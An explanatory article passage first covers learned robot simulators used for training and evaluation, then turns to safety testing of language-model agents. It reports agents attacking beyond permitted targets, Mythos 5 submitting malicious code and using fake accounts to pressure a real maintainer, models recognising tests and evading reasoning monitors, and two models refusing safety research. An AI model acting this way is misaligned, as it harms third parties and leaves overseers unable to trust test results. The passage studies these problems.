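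The simulator learned each of six tasks from about two hours of recordings with a two-armed robot. It runs at more than 50 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card, which is fast enough for a person to control the simulated arms but slow for reinforcement learning. Eight such cards would need about two weeks to produce 500 million steps. Truong and colleagues produced that many in three days on eight processors, using a simulator that didn't model the robot's legs.

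To test the simulator as a source of training data, the team collected 100 demonstrations in the simulator and 100 in the real world for each of three tasks: fitting a plug into a socket, folding a cloth and pushing a T-shaped block. They trained four types of policy on each set and ran them on the real robot. On average, the policies trained on simulated data did about as well as those trained on real data. On the plug task, policies trained on simulated data with touch did much better than those trained on real data without it.

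To test whether the simulator could be used for evaluation, the team ran policies from different stages of training 20 times each in the simulator and 20 times each on the robot. The success rates were strongly correlated on all three tasks. But policies from early and late in training differ greatly, so ranking them is easier than choosing between two finished ones. Twenty trials also leave a lot of uncertainty, since a policy that succeeds in ten of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

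The policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so the training result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would exploit the simulator's errors. Wang and colleagues warn that the cloth in their online demo will look strange if users move the arms somewhere the training data didn't cover.

World Labs makes a similar claim for a commercial system in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The company says that policies trained entirely in its simulations work on real robots, and that tests in those simulations predict which policies will do better and where they will fail.

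### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Developers test the safety of language-model agents in simulated workplaces. The agent gets a job, some files and a few tools, and the developers check whether it does something harmful, such as going beyond its permissions. Unlike most robot tests, these tests have to look real to the system being tested, because a language model may recognise that the situation is artificial.

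Small details can reveal to a model that it is in a simulator. In a simulated company, every email in the inbox may relate to the same dilemma, or a server may contain only the one file that the model shouldn't open, whereas real workplaces are full of irrelevant material. If the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would, the test overstates its safety. The model might also do something it would avoid in reality because it believes that nobody can be hurt. A developer who sees only the final score can't tell which has happened.

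OpenAI built a test based on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks anything beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. However, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In separate tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast.

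Suppose a model passes all 100 test runs. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 3%. But if it recognised 41 of those runs as tests, and that alone was enough to make it behave well, only the other 59 are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the limit rises to about 5%. The true rate could be higher still if the model tends to recognise the scenarios in which it would otherwise be most likely to misbehave.

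Newer models have made this harder to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra did. But the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the tests. The card also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a lack of visible suspicion isn't good evidence that the model took a test for real work.

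### A test that reached the real internet

An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided some evidence of how models behave when the targets are real. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to the institute's report, which Constellation Research quotes in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

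The model may have attacked because it thought the developer was part of the simulation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the challenge. The attack rate didn't fall, although when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed the researchers.

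Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both, and the attack rate alone can't show which.

The incident doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use either. The model ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally available models, and the institute said the conditions didn't reflect commercial use, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Even a test with a perfectly realistic environment can differ from real use in how the developers set up the model.

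Telling a model that it is in a simulation creates a different risk. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The company later searched its records of other tests for similar cases and found none that were as severe.

The institute has also tried to make its tests more realistic. It simulated an AI company in which models worked as coding assistants, to find out whether they would sabotage safety research. According to a summary on the website Nexairi Mentis, the models couldn't reliably distinguish these scenarios from real use, and the institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. But two of them often refused to do safety-related research. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so those runs provide little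 evidence of what it would do if it accepted.
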